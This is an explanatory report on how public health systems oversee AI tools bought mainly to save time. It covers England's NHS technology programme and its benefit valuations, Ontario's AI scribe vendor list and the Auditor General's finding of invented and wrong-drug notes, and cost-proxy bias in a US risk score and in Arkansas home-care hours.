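# Oversight of AI introduced into public health systems for efficiency rather than accuracy

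## Why public health systems buy AI to save time and money

In a public health system, the state or compulsory public insurance pays for most health care, whoever delivers it. Examples include the UK's National Health Service (NHS), Canada's provincial systems, and the US programmes Medicare and Medicaid. (Epidemic tracking, often called "public health", is a separate matter.) These systems now buy artificial intelligence on a large scale, much of it to save staff time, shorten queues and hold down spending. Oversight of such tools means the checks that hospitals, regulators and governments make before and after a tool goes into use. The efficiency aim makes those checks harder, because a buyer who wants to save time will tend to judge a tool by the time it saves, which can increase while care gets worse.

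Efficiency appeals to the NHS because the government fixes its budget in advance and most care is free, so waiting lists grow when demand exceeds capacity. In England the list for planned treatment stood at 7.31 million in November 2025, according to NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026). The official standard is that 92% of waits should last less than 18 weeks. Kirby (2026) reported in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* that about 65% do, and that the NHS has missed the standard for around a decade. On recent trends, it will take 35 weeks to treat 92% of patients by 2029. In Wales, about 563,500 people were waiting in September 2026, as Mansfield (2026) reported in *NHS waiting list rises for sixth month in a row*.

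Money and staff are both short. The Institute for Government's *Public services performance tracker 2025* put expected growth in health spending at 2.8% a year in real terms for the rest of the parliament, and reported that 32 of England's 42 integrated care boards (the local bodies that plan and pay for care) were forecasting a deficit. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *The State of Emergency Medicine in England* includes a March 2026 survey of the doctors who lead accident and emergency departments. Around 60% called their department moderately understaffed, and just over a fifth severely understaffed. In some areas, financial pressure had delayed or frozen the hiring of senior clinicians.

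A system in that position can ask for more money or try to get more out of its existing staff. James Murray, the Health Secretary, told MPs at a July hearing that more funding alone would not be enough (Health and Social Care Committee, *The Work of the Department*, 2026). He said reform had to improve services "while improving productivity and keeping costs under control", and his first example was an AI tool.

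Higher productivity does not always shorten queues by much, though. Hospitals in England recently beat the government's 2% productivity target, yet the waiting list fell only from 7.5 million to 7.4 million between March 2024 and March 2025, according to Healthcare Management's *Higher hospital productivity not resulting in large fall in wait times*, an account of work by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economics research institute. The institute suggested that this was because each patient was having more appointments and operations before discharge, as Newton (2025) reported in *Hospital productivity outperforming targets*. Neither the productivity figure nor the waiting list figure measures whether the extra treatment benefited patients.

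### The kinds of tool

Five kinds of software matter most here.

- Triage tools sort patients by urgency and send each one to a service or a place in the queue.
- Scheduling tools predict such things as who will miss an appointment or how long an operation will take, and help managers fill clinics, theatres and beds.
- AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. The NHS calls them ambient voice technology.
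- Image-reading tools look for signs of disease in scans and photographs. The NHS already uses AI to spot strokes and skin cancers early, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026); the MHRA is the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices.
- Coverage tools help an insurer decide whether to pay for a treatment or a longer stay. They matter more in the United States than in the NHS.

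An error means something different for each kind of tool. A scribe can leave a symptom out of the note, while a scheduling tool can give a slot to the wrong person. For tools that sort patients into groups, the terms are standard. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition or an urgent need that the tool correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without that condition or need that the tool correctly leaves unflagged. Overall accuracy is the share of all patients that the tool puts in the right group. Throughput is the number of patients or tasks the service handles in a given time, so it describes the service more than the software.

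These can diverge. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients contact a service in a day and 20 of them need to see someone urgently. A clinician spends ten minutes on each patient the tool flags and one minute on each of the others.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients flagged (of 20) | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Other patients flagged (of 980) | 0 | 49 | 98 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 60% | 90% |
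| Specificity | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Throughput (patients per clinician-hour) | 60 | 39 | 29 |

Tool A rates everybody as non-urgent. It has the highest overall accuracy and throughput of the three tools, but it misses all 20 urgent patients, the ones the service most needs to find. Its accuracy is high only because urgent patients are rare, so a tool that never flags anyone is right 980 times out of 1,000. Tool C has the lowest accuracy and throughput, but it is the one most patients would want to assess them when they call.

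However, Tool C takes about 34 hours of clinicians' time, compared with 17 for Tool A, and most of the extra time goes to people who turn out not to need urgent care. If those hours are taken from other patients' care, those patients wait longer. The right trade-off depends on what happens to the missed patients and the delayed ones, which the table doesn't show.

A tool can also be accurate but useless because nobody can act on its output. Software that perfectly predicted which A&E patients would need a ward bed would not get them into one if the wards stayed full. Professionals seem to recognise this. In early 2026, the MHRA held discussions with 117 people from 31 organisations for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body, and found strong scepticism about relying on accuracy scores or efficiency gains from controlled settings. Participants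 wanted evidence of benefit to real patients.

### England's £10 billion programme

England is the leading current case of buying on this scale. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* sets out how it will spend £10 billion over three years. The plan was announced on 4 July 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026). The money will pay for technology, digital systems and data in general, as well as cyber security and a Single Patient Record, which will give specialists across the NHS a patient's full history. The announcement gives no separate figure for AI, so pharmaphorum's *AI-powered triage is coming to the NHS App* overstates the plan somewhat by describing the whole sum as money to deploy AI.

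One of the first two AI tools is a triage tool inside the NHS App, the service's app for patients. It adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either passes the information to clinicians, who decide on priority, or directs the patient to a family doctor (GP), a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care advice. The difference matters for oversight because clinicians may never hear about a patient whom the tool sends straight to self-care. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months of the announcement and to be available to all App users by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice as they do now.

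The other priority is AI scribes. The national rollout starts with hospital appointments without an overnight stay, and Murray told the committee it would cover all of England by 2028. Four hospital trusts in south-west London are introducing scribes now, and trusts in Liverpool and Manchester are extending theirs to more than 3,000 clinicians. Clinicians read and sign off each draft note, so there is, in Murray's words, "still a human eye going over them". More than 500,000 NHS staff are also getting Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant, to draft documents and analyse data.

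NHS England justified these tools mostly on grounds of time. It cited a shorter telephone queue in a pilot at one Sussex practice, minutes saved per shift with scribes, and days of administration saved per month with Copilot. It also gave an estimate of £41 billion in total benefits over ten years and reported that patient satisfaction held up in the Sussex pilot. The announcement gives no sensitivity for the triage tool, so a reader cannot tell from it how many urgent patients the tool would send to the wrong place. The tool is not necessarily unsafe, but the choice of results shows what NHS England thought would persuade people.

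There is also some doubt about how the saved time will be used. NHS England and Murray both said that clinicians would use it to see more patients. But according to a report leaked in May and mentioned in pharmaphorum's article, AI would let the NHS save money by reining in its recruitment targets. A hospital cannot use the same freed hour both to see more patients and to employ fewer people. Hospitals that lack basic infrastructure may not save any time at all. Layla Moran, who chairs the committee, told Murray that many clinicians would reply that their wi-fi does not work. He agreed that this was a serious point and said that his department was looking at the minimum foundations hospitals need before they can adopt the new tools.

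### What waiting does to patients

Speed, like accuracy, is a medical concern and not just a managerial one, because waiting harms patients and probably kills some of them.

The most widely quoted estimate for England comes from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which represents A&E doctors. *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) links 15,860 excess deaths in 2025 to long waits in A&E, up from 1,657 in 2015. Earlier research had found one extra death for every 72 patients who spent eight to twelve hours in A&E before admission to a ward. In 2025, 1,141,944 patients who needed a ward waited twelve hours or more, and the college divided that number by 72. Harm per patient is presumably no smaller for these longer waits, which may be why the college calls its figure conservative. But the ratio comes from admissions between 2016 and 2018, and the estimate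 depends on it still holding.

The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) also links long stays in A&E to a higher risk of death. It covers 6.7 million people who attended a major A&E department in 2021 and early 2022, excluding the most critical cases. After adjustment for age, deprivation, existing illness, the reason for the visit and other factors, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving A&E were 2.1 times higher for people who had spent twelve hours there than for people who had spent two. The absolute risks are often small. For a 20-year-old, the odds were 4.6 times higher after twelve hours, but the risk was still only roughly 0.1%, compared with 0.02% after two hours. The ONS did not call the link causal, since it had no data on overcrowding and some people wait longer because they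 need specialist treatment.

I would not lean on the exact number of deaths, but the direction is hard to doubt.

 A tool that really did shorten these waits could make a fair number of mistakes and still leave patients better off overall.

It is less clear whether the tools England is buying would shorten these waits. The college blames "exit block" above all, where patients whom A&E staff have assessed cannot leave because no ward has a bed for them. Hospital beds were 93.1% full on average in 2025, and on a typical day 12,906 patients were well enough to go home but still in hospital. Writing notes faster and sorting arrivals better do little to free those beds. In its report, the college also accuses the NHS of pursuing one target at the expense of another. For example, emergency doctors told it that they come under pressure to move patients to same-day units simply because the waiting-time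 clock stops there.

The argument for speed looks stronger when it comes to access to GPs. In the previous year, 48% of the public had put off or avoided contacting their practice about a health concern, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Half of the public avoided contacting their GP about a health concern*. Of those, 30% said one reason was that they did not expect to get a suitable appointment. A patient who never gets through is worse off than one triaged by an imperfect tool, and the fair comparison for that patient is between the tool and no care.

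### What the public asked for

In the spring of 2026 the Health Foundation, a think tank, and the polling company Ipsos asked 78 members of the public about the choice between speed and accuracy. The participants met in workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, both online and in person. Accuracy was their highest priority for regulation, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They saw speed as a secondary benefit that could help tackle waits, but only once accuracy and human oversight were assured. They accepted lighter rules for administrative tools and wanted stricter ones for tools that help with diagnosis. In general they expected a tool to match or beat the clinician who would otherwise do the job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". If that means a clinician who is not rushed, the standard is demanding, because an overstretched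 service often has no such clinician available.

Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*. Seventy-eight people cannot represent the whole country, though a workshop gives them more time to think than a questionnaire does. Their views do not contradict what people said when the government consulted them on its ten-year plan for the NHS. The UK government's *What success looks like for the 10 Year Health Plan* records that participants in public events named access to care as the most immediate priority. The consultation question was about what the NHS should fix first, while the workshop question was about what regulators of AI should insist on, and people can want an appointment sooner and still expect the software that allocates it to be right.

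The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), a larger survey of 8,000 people in the UK, found similar but more mixed views. When asked to choose, 70% said it was more important for a human to check an AI tool's outputs, while 30% said it was more important for people to get their test results as quickly as possible. For health advice, 55% prioritised hearing from a person and 45% prioritised speed. AI-generated advice for non-urgent problems was the least popular of the proposed new uses of the NHS App, with 49% happy to use it and 32% not. In the lowest socioeconomic group, slightly more people would refuse it than use it.

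## Business cases and procurement scores

Officials decide the purpose of an AI tool long before anyone uses it on a patient. They set out what they expect to get for the money in a business case, then use a scoring sheet to decide which suppliers qualify. If accuracy counts for little in either document, the hospital or practice that later runs the tool inherits an aim it did not set. NHS England has published the figures behind its technology programme, and an audit in Ontario has disclosed a scoring sheet line by line.

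In England, the government's spending settlement includes a productivity target of 2% a year. *Productivity plan* (O'Mahony, 2026), a paper for a public NHS England meeting, relies on technology to push productivity past its current frontier, though it also aims to maximise health outcomes by moving care out of hospitals. Under an unpublished government plan, digital investment is to deliver 49% of the productivity targets in the ten-year plan for the NHS, according to Digital Health's *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* (2026). A digital programme meant to help meet those targets has to show that it saves staff time, whatever else it does.

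### How NHS England reached £43 billion

Six weeks after the £10 billion announcement in July, NHS England's *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* (2026) raised the estimate of total benefits by March 2036 from £41 billion to £43 billion. The total covers 261 benefits in seven programmes, two of which account for 72% of it. Services for patients, including the NHS App, contribute £15.9 billion, and Frontline Productivity, which includes AI scribes, contributes £15.3 billion.

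NHS England sorts the benefits into 13 categories and gives a typical method for valuing each. These seven matter most here.

| Benefit | Typical method of valuing it |
|---|---|
| Clinical staff time saved | Hours saved × hourly cost of clinical staff |
| Right service (or self-care) first time | Avoided activity × cost difference between the actual and the optimal route |
| Shorter hospital stays | Bed days released × cost per bed day |
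| Fewer missed appointments | Missed appointments avoided × cost of each, or the extra activity they allow |
| Faster diagnosis | Avoided complications, lower treatment costs and better health outcomes |
| Improved wellness | Quality of life, productivity gains or lower use of services |
| Decision support for clinicians | Better outcomes, fewer adverse events, less variation or fewer inappropriate treatments |

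The last three put a value on health itself, at least in part, and a further category, preventing illness, counts the cost of the cases avoided. But health outcomes count for little in the parts of the programme that cover scribes and triage. Most of the Frontline Productivity benefits are savings in staff time, although the programme also claims some improvement in wellness. The five benefits NHS England lists under "Access, Triage and Navigation" are three savings in GPs' time, less administration, and better patient information in hospital records, and they do not include getting urgent patients to the right place sooner.

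The method for valuing staff time gives a higher score when doctors check an AI scribe's drafts less carefully. Suppose a doctor whose time costs £60 an hour used to spend ten minutes writing each note. If she now spends three minutes checking a scribe's draft, the method counts seven minutes saved, worth £7. If she only glances at the draft before signing it, the method counts nearly ten minutes, worth nearly £10. It subtracts nothing for errors she misses, because they take up no staff time on the day she signs.

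For triage, the method depends on knowing the "optimal" route. Suppose (the prices are invented) that a GP appointment costs £40 and self-care advice costs £2. Each patient who takes the advice instead of the appointment saves the NHS £38, but only if self-care was right for that patient. The calculation therefore needs the tool's error rate. An analyst who assumed that the tool always recommends the optimal route would count every diversion as a saving, including the dangerous ones. NHS England's account does not explain how its analysts identify the optimal route.

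### A discount for doubt

NHS England discounts the claimed gains. Assessors give each benefit a confidence percentage and multiply its value by it. The percentages run from 2% to 30% for Frontline Productivity, compared with 20% to 95% for the patient services. Since no Frontline Productivity benefit kept more than 30% of its value, the programme's £15.3 billion must have come from original claims of at least £51 billion, which is more than the published total for all seven programmes. The first claims may have been inflated, or the assessors may have discounted them heavily. In either case, the £15.3 billion already allows for most of the claimed gains not being achieved.

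A confidence percentage can shrink a projected gain but can't turn it into a loss. For example, analysts might first estimate a benefit at £100 million, then cut it to 10%, leaving £10 million. If errors in the new notes led to £15 million of extra treatment, the service would end up £5 million worse off, but even a confidence figure of 2% would still show a gain of £2 million. The business case needs a separate line for harm to show such a loss. The full business cases may have one, but the published breakdown doesn't.

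NHS England is less confident about more innovative services, and gives AI scribes and AI triage as examples "for which the evidence base is weaker". In July it put these same two tools first and described scribes as "proven" to cut administration in hospital appointments without an overnight stay. Both statements can be true, since a tool may save time in some clinics while its national value over ten years remains unknown. NHS England's reason for going ahead anyway was that "patients expect us to be adopting these technologies at speed". It offered no evidence for this, and members of the public in the Health Foundation's workshops had asked for accuracy first.

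NHS England also complains about the rules for business cases, which follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. A government review in 2025 found that the Green Book's methods seek "unrealistic up-front certainty" from digital projects, and NHS England is working with the Treasury to update the guidance. The complaint is reasonable about savings, because nobody can know in 2026 what an AI scribe will save in 2035, but it is much weaker about errors, because a buyer can measure how often the scribe gets a drug wrong before the contract is signed.

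Most of the £15.3 billion isn't money that anyone can spend. NHS England treats all the productivity savings in this programme as "non-cash releasing", which means that staff gain time but no budget falls. The savings would turn into cash only if hospitals cut staffing or agency spending as a result. Until then, their value depends on what clinicians do with the hours, but multiplying hours saved by hourly cost gives the same figure however the hours are used. There is some evidence on this from Canada, where a national programme gave family doctors and other primary care clinicians a year's funded use of a scribe. About three-quarters of them reported saving time, according to C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting on health AI. Of those, about half spent it on other administrative or clinical tasks, and roughly a fifth, or about 15% of all the clinicians, used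 it to see or take on more patients. The rest may have used the time well, on careful notes or on going home earlier, but the benefit would not show up in the waiting list.

### How Ontario scored its scribes

Ontario wanted scribes for much the same reason as England. *Tender-20123*, a page on the arrangement by Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, describes a tool to reduce practitioners' administrative burden so that they can focus more on patients. OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, ties the programme to an initiative called Patients Before Paperwork. The Ministry of Health started the programme and pays part of the cost. Supply Ontario invited bids and drew up a list of approved vendors, which took effect in April 2025. Doctors can buy from the list at a discount, but can also use scribes that aren't on it.

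Ontario Auditor General Shelley Spence's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how vendors got onto the list in two stages. Vendors first declared that their scribes met certain requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored each bid out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors | Share of points earned |
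|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 | 68% |
| System security, including outside reports | 93 | 55 | 59% |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format (templates, several speakers, languages) | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
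| **Total** | **530** | **405** | **76%** |

A vendor needed 371 points to qualify, and there was no minimum for any single criterion. A scribe that scored zero for accuracy could still reach 510 points. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, of which 12 were for accuracy, and would still have qualified with 393 without them. A bidder could score zero for accuracy, bias controls and everything under system security, and still qualify with 407 points if it did well enough on the other criteria.

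By comparison, points for local presence, including ownership, partnerships and the location of the vendor's headquarters, made up 30% of the total. The pass mark was 70%, so a foreign company that earned none of these points would have needed a perfect score on every other criterion to get onto the list. A vendor could also earn 53 points by accepting Supply Ontario's standard contract without changes, more than twice what it could earn for flawless notes.

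Local industry, privacy law and a quick contract outweighed accuracy on the scoring sheet. The table doesn't quite show efficiency beating accuracy, because no criterion measured how much time a scribe saved, and ease of use and price together carried only 28 points. Efficiency mattered earlier, as the reason for having a programme at all. Nothing in the scoring sheet prevented the selection of a scribe that failed at the main clinical task of recording what happened.

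Besides the 20 points, the clinical format score also had some bearing on accuracy, because Supply Ontario asked in that section whether vendors monitored and improved the accuracy of their notes. However, that question covered only vendors' practices, and a vendor with good practices can still have a poor product.

### Two recordings

The 20 points for accuracy were based on a small test in which Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their AI scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, the provincial health agency, checked the notes against the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved.

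- Nine scribes made things up. Some added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody on the recording had mentioned. Evaluators also found notes with "no masses found", or with signs of anxiety, when the conversation had touched on neither.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these did so in both.

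All 20 made at least one of these kinds of error. A wrong drug or an invented examination result can mislead the next clinician who opens the record, because they weren't in the room and have no particular reason to doubt it.

The errors appeared even though the test conditions favoured the vendors. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises, with no live demonstration, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. According to the audit, a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the result. There is no evidence that any of them did so.

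Still, the figures do not show how often a scribe gets a drug wrong in practice. All the vendors worked from the same two recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to make out could have caused errors in many of their notes. Two recordings are also far too few to show that a scribe is safe. A product that made a serious error in one note out of ten would produce two notes with no serious errors 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A larger test might have separated the better products from the worse, but under this scoring system its results would have changed each vendor's total by 20 points at most.

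The test showed that the evaluators saw the problems before the list existed. They wrote them down and deducted an average of eight points out of 530 per vendor.

Supply Ontario handled security in a similar way. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside audit report or recognised security certificate, and five submitted no assessment of threats or privacy risks, although all declared they had the documents. The bidding rules let vendors give a date when they would supply them. Yet Supply Ontario tells doctors that vendors had to provide at least one recognised certificate.

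Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors' own word was the audit's most important finding, more important than the invented content that made headlines. Their reason is that the list was a promise to doctors. When it opened, OntarioMD's chief medical officer called it "a curated selection" and named documentation accuracy among the criteria, as Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) reported. In February 2026 Supply Ontario was still advertising "a safe, secure, and vetted tool". A doctor who read that would reasonably assume that scribes that got drugs wrong had been rejected.

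### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

Spence recommended that Supply Ontario give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight in future AI purchases, and that it set a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, saying that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these matters enough weight. This is not a strong defence on accuracy, because the mandatory stage relied on vendors' declarations about their own products.

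Supply Ontario agreed to set a minimum score for accuracy, which matters more than giving accuracy a heavier weight. In a scoring system that simply adds up points, a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, and a heavier weight only increases the number of points to make up. Suppose Supply Ontario had made accuracy worth 100 points and kept everything else the same. The total would be 610 and a 70% pass mark would be 427, so a scribe with no points for accuracy could still pass, because the other criteria are worth 510. A minimum accuracy score would exclude that scribe whatever the weight.

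Supply Ontario promised minimum thresholds "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized", but its reply does not mention a threshold for accuracy. It may intend to set one, but if it doesn't, the next scribe could pass in the same way these did.

Supply Ontario's other replies to the audit vary in firmness. It will require vendors to submit bias test results, whereas before they only had to describe their processes. It agreed that live demonstrations should be mandatory but promised only to "consider" using them. The audit also found that scribes on the list did not have to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note, and Supply Ontario will work with vendors to see whether such a step is feasible.

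In January 2026, after the auditor's fieldwork had ended but before she reported, Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply, asking for companies with the "systems, scale, and capacity" to serve the whole province. The list has grown to 29 vendors.

### "Doctors make any final decisions"

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, rejected the auditor's conclusions. He told reporters that practitioners always review the notes before making a decision and that the errors had arisen only in testing. He added that doctors who use AI scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* quotes him as saying that "doctors make any final decisions" on prescribing.

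The point about testing is true but doesn't help him much. The errors came from a test meant to decide which products doctors could buy, and all 20 of these products passed. Scribes were already in use by then. Spence said her doctor had one running at a recent appointment, and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript afterwards.

The more serious defence is that doctors review the scribe's drafts, and most doctors who have commented on the audit also make it. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares a scribe's draft to a medical student's notes, which the doctor is responsible for correcting. If doctors reliably catch the errors, a scribe can be quite inaccurate and still do no harm. But Crawford offered no evidence that they do, and the scoring sheet contained none. The defence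 also weakens the claim about hours saved, because careful review takes up some of those hours.

Critics also object that the test is out of date. It took place in 2024, and the models have improved a good deal since. Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, said it was "not news" that scribes of that period made things up, and complained of "attacks by ill-informed accountants", as reported in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He also warned that without an official programme, doctors would turn to consumer tools that nobody manages.

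Falk is right that the 2024 results are a poor guide to current error rates, but Supply Ontario had those results when it approved the vendors. A scoring system that can approve a scribe with no points for accuracy is flawed whichever year's models it evaluates. The errors have also persisted. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published tests of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In one consultation, a mock clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace instead, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). One example doesn't show how often such errors occur, but a note containing this kind of mistake can still look plausible to a reader.

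Doctors also find errors in ordinary use. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician, told Glauser that his AI scribe once recorded that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and that it wrote that another patient, who had two alcoholic drinks a week, did not drink. He corrected both errors immediately and considers the tool highly accurate overall.

He also wouldn't want to give up the scribe, which lets him look at his patients instead of his laptop and gets him home half an hour earlier. For Henry Li, an emergency doctor in Edmonton, the main benefit is a lighter mental load on a busy shift. In the evaluation of Canada's national programme, roughly 90% of clinicians rated their scribe as valuable to their practice and about 80% felt more engaged with patients, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. These are good reasons to want scribes, and relief from exhaustion may well make doctors safer. But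 the reports come from the people whose time the tool saves, and they can judge their own relief much better than the errors they didn't notice.

The same national programme suggests that a buyer can ask more of vendors without slowing the whole rollout. Its outside advisory group helped test the vendors and watched live demonstrations, and more than 10,000 clinicians still registered within two weeks of launch.

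Some people think better purchasing is not enough. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) acknowledge that promoters credit scribes with reducing burnout, but advise patients to refuse them because of the risks. Refusing may be difficult. A participant at the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked not to have a scribe in the room.

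In July 2026 Ontario opened bidding for a single medical record system for primary care, with Supply Ontario again among the agencies involved, according to Santis Health's *Rapid Recap* (2026). Raza and Spithoff had urged the province to apply the lessons of the scribe list before that bidding began. Supply Ontario promised its minimum thresholds for "AI-related systems", which may not include a medical record system.

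## Prediction targets that stand in for medical need

A minimum score for accuracy would keep the worst scribes off a list like Ontario's, but it would not exclude a tool that accurately predicts the wrong thing. This is a particular danger with software used to decide who gets care, because medical need is hard to measure. Health systems keep good records of each patient's costs, length of stay and hours of home care. Developers often train a model to predict one of these quantities, known as a proxy target, and the buyer then reads the prediction as an estimate of need.

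Cost, length of stay and hours of care measure the care people received, which depends on what they could reach and what somebody agreed to pay for. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argued that health data measure both a model's inputs and its outcomes imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment. For example, if doctors order too few heart tests for women, the records will understate how many women have heart disease, and a model trained on those records will underestimate women's risk.

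### The arithmetic of unequal access

Suppose a patient needs care worth *N* pounds. That patient costs *N* in a group with full access to care, but only *aN* in a group that receives a fraction *a* of the care it needs. If a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least *c*, and the predictions are perfect, patients with poorer access get in only when *aN* ≥ *c*, which means *N* ≥ *c*/*a*.

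With *a* = 0.8 and *c* = £10,000, patients without full access must have need worth at least £12,500 to qualify. A patient whose need is worth £11,000 would therefore qualify only with full access.

The model in this example predicts cost perfectly, so more data or a better algorithm would not close the gap. Moving the threshold (a separate decision) changes who is affected but leaves the ratio between the two groups the same. The gap can also grow. If exclusion from the programme reduces the worse-served group's care by another tenth, *a* falls to 0.72, and a model retrained on the new records would admit its members only at about £13,900.

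### A risk score that predicted spending

The best-known case is a commercial risk score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the scores, inputs, prediction target and later health records for patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers rarely get all of that for a commercial product. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Only 29% were on Medicare and the rest had commercial insurance, but government agencies used similar tools.

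The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The model did not use race as an input.

The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

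The model had predicted total medical spending, and it had done so well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Since Black patients' average cost was $8,442, they received very roughly 82% of the spending that equally ill White patients did. With *a* at 0.82, the formula above implies that a Black patient had to be about 21% sicker to get the same score, which is not far from the 26% that the researchers measured. (Counting illnesses is not the same as valuing need in dollars, so the match is only approximate.)

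All the patients had insurance, so other barriers must have caused the shortfall. The researchers pointed to transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' own bias. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Models that predict missed appointments can have the same weakness, because transport and work also affect who turns up.

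An evaluator who checked the score against spending would have judged it accurate and fair. This was the usual check, and the Society of Actuaries had used it to assess the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. Cost was an understandable choice of target, since the programme existed partly to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

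| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group also accounted for about a quarter less spending, which a manager judged on spending would count as a loss. I suspect that manager would be wrong to mind, because care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and most of that spending can't be prevented this way. Patients selected by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, against 18.7% for the model trained on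 total cost, so even a buyer who cared only about savings had a reason to change the target.

Doctors' judgment corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

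The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

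That was an experiment, and the paper describes only a plan to include the change in a later version of the product. The researchers also offered other organisations free help to remove bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Neither the experiment nor the offer shows how many of the tools in use were given new targets. The study did show that the fault can be fixed with little effort if somebody with access to the data looks for it.

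### Home-care hours in Arkansas

People harmed by the risk score missed out on extra help. States have also used formulas to set how much basic care people get under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for attendants who help disabled people dress, wash and stay in their own homes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they got. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm sorted the person into one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups" and set the hours, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* explains.

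Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut hours by an average of 43%, which would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. A judge temporarily stopped the state from reducing their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017 (Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). The courts accepted that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, but those conclusions do not confirm the 43% figure.

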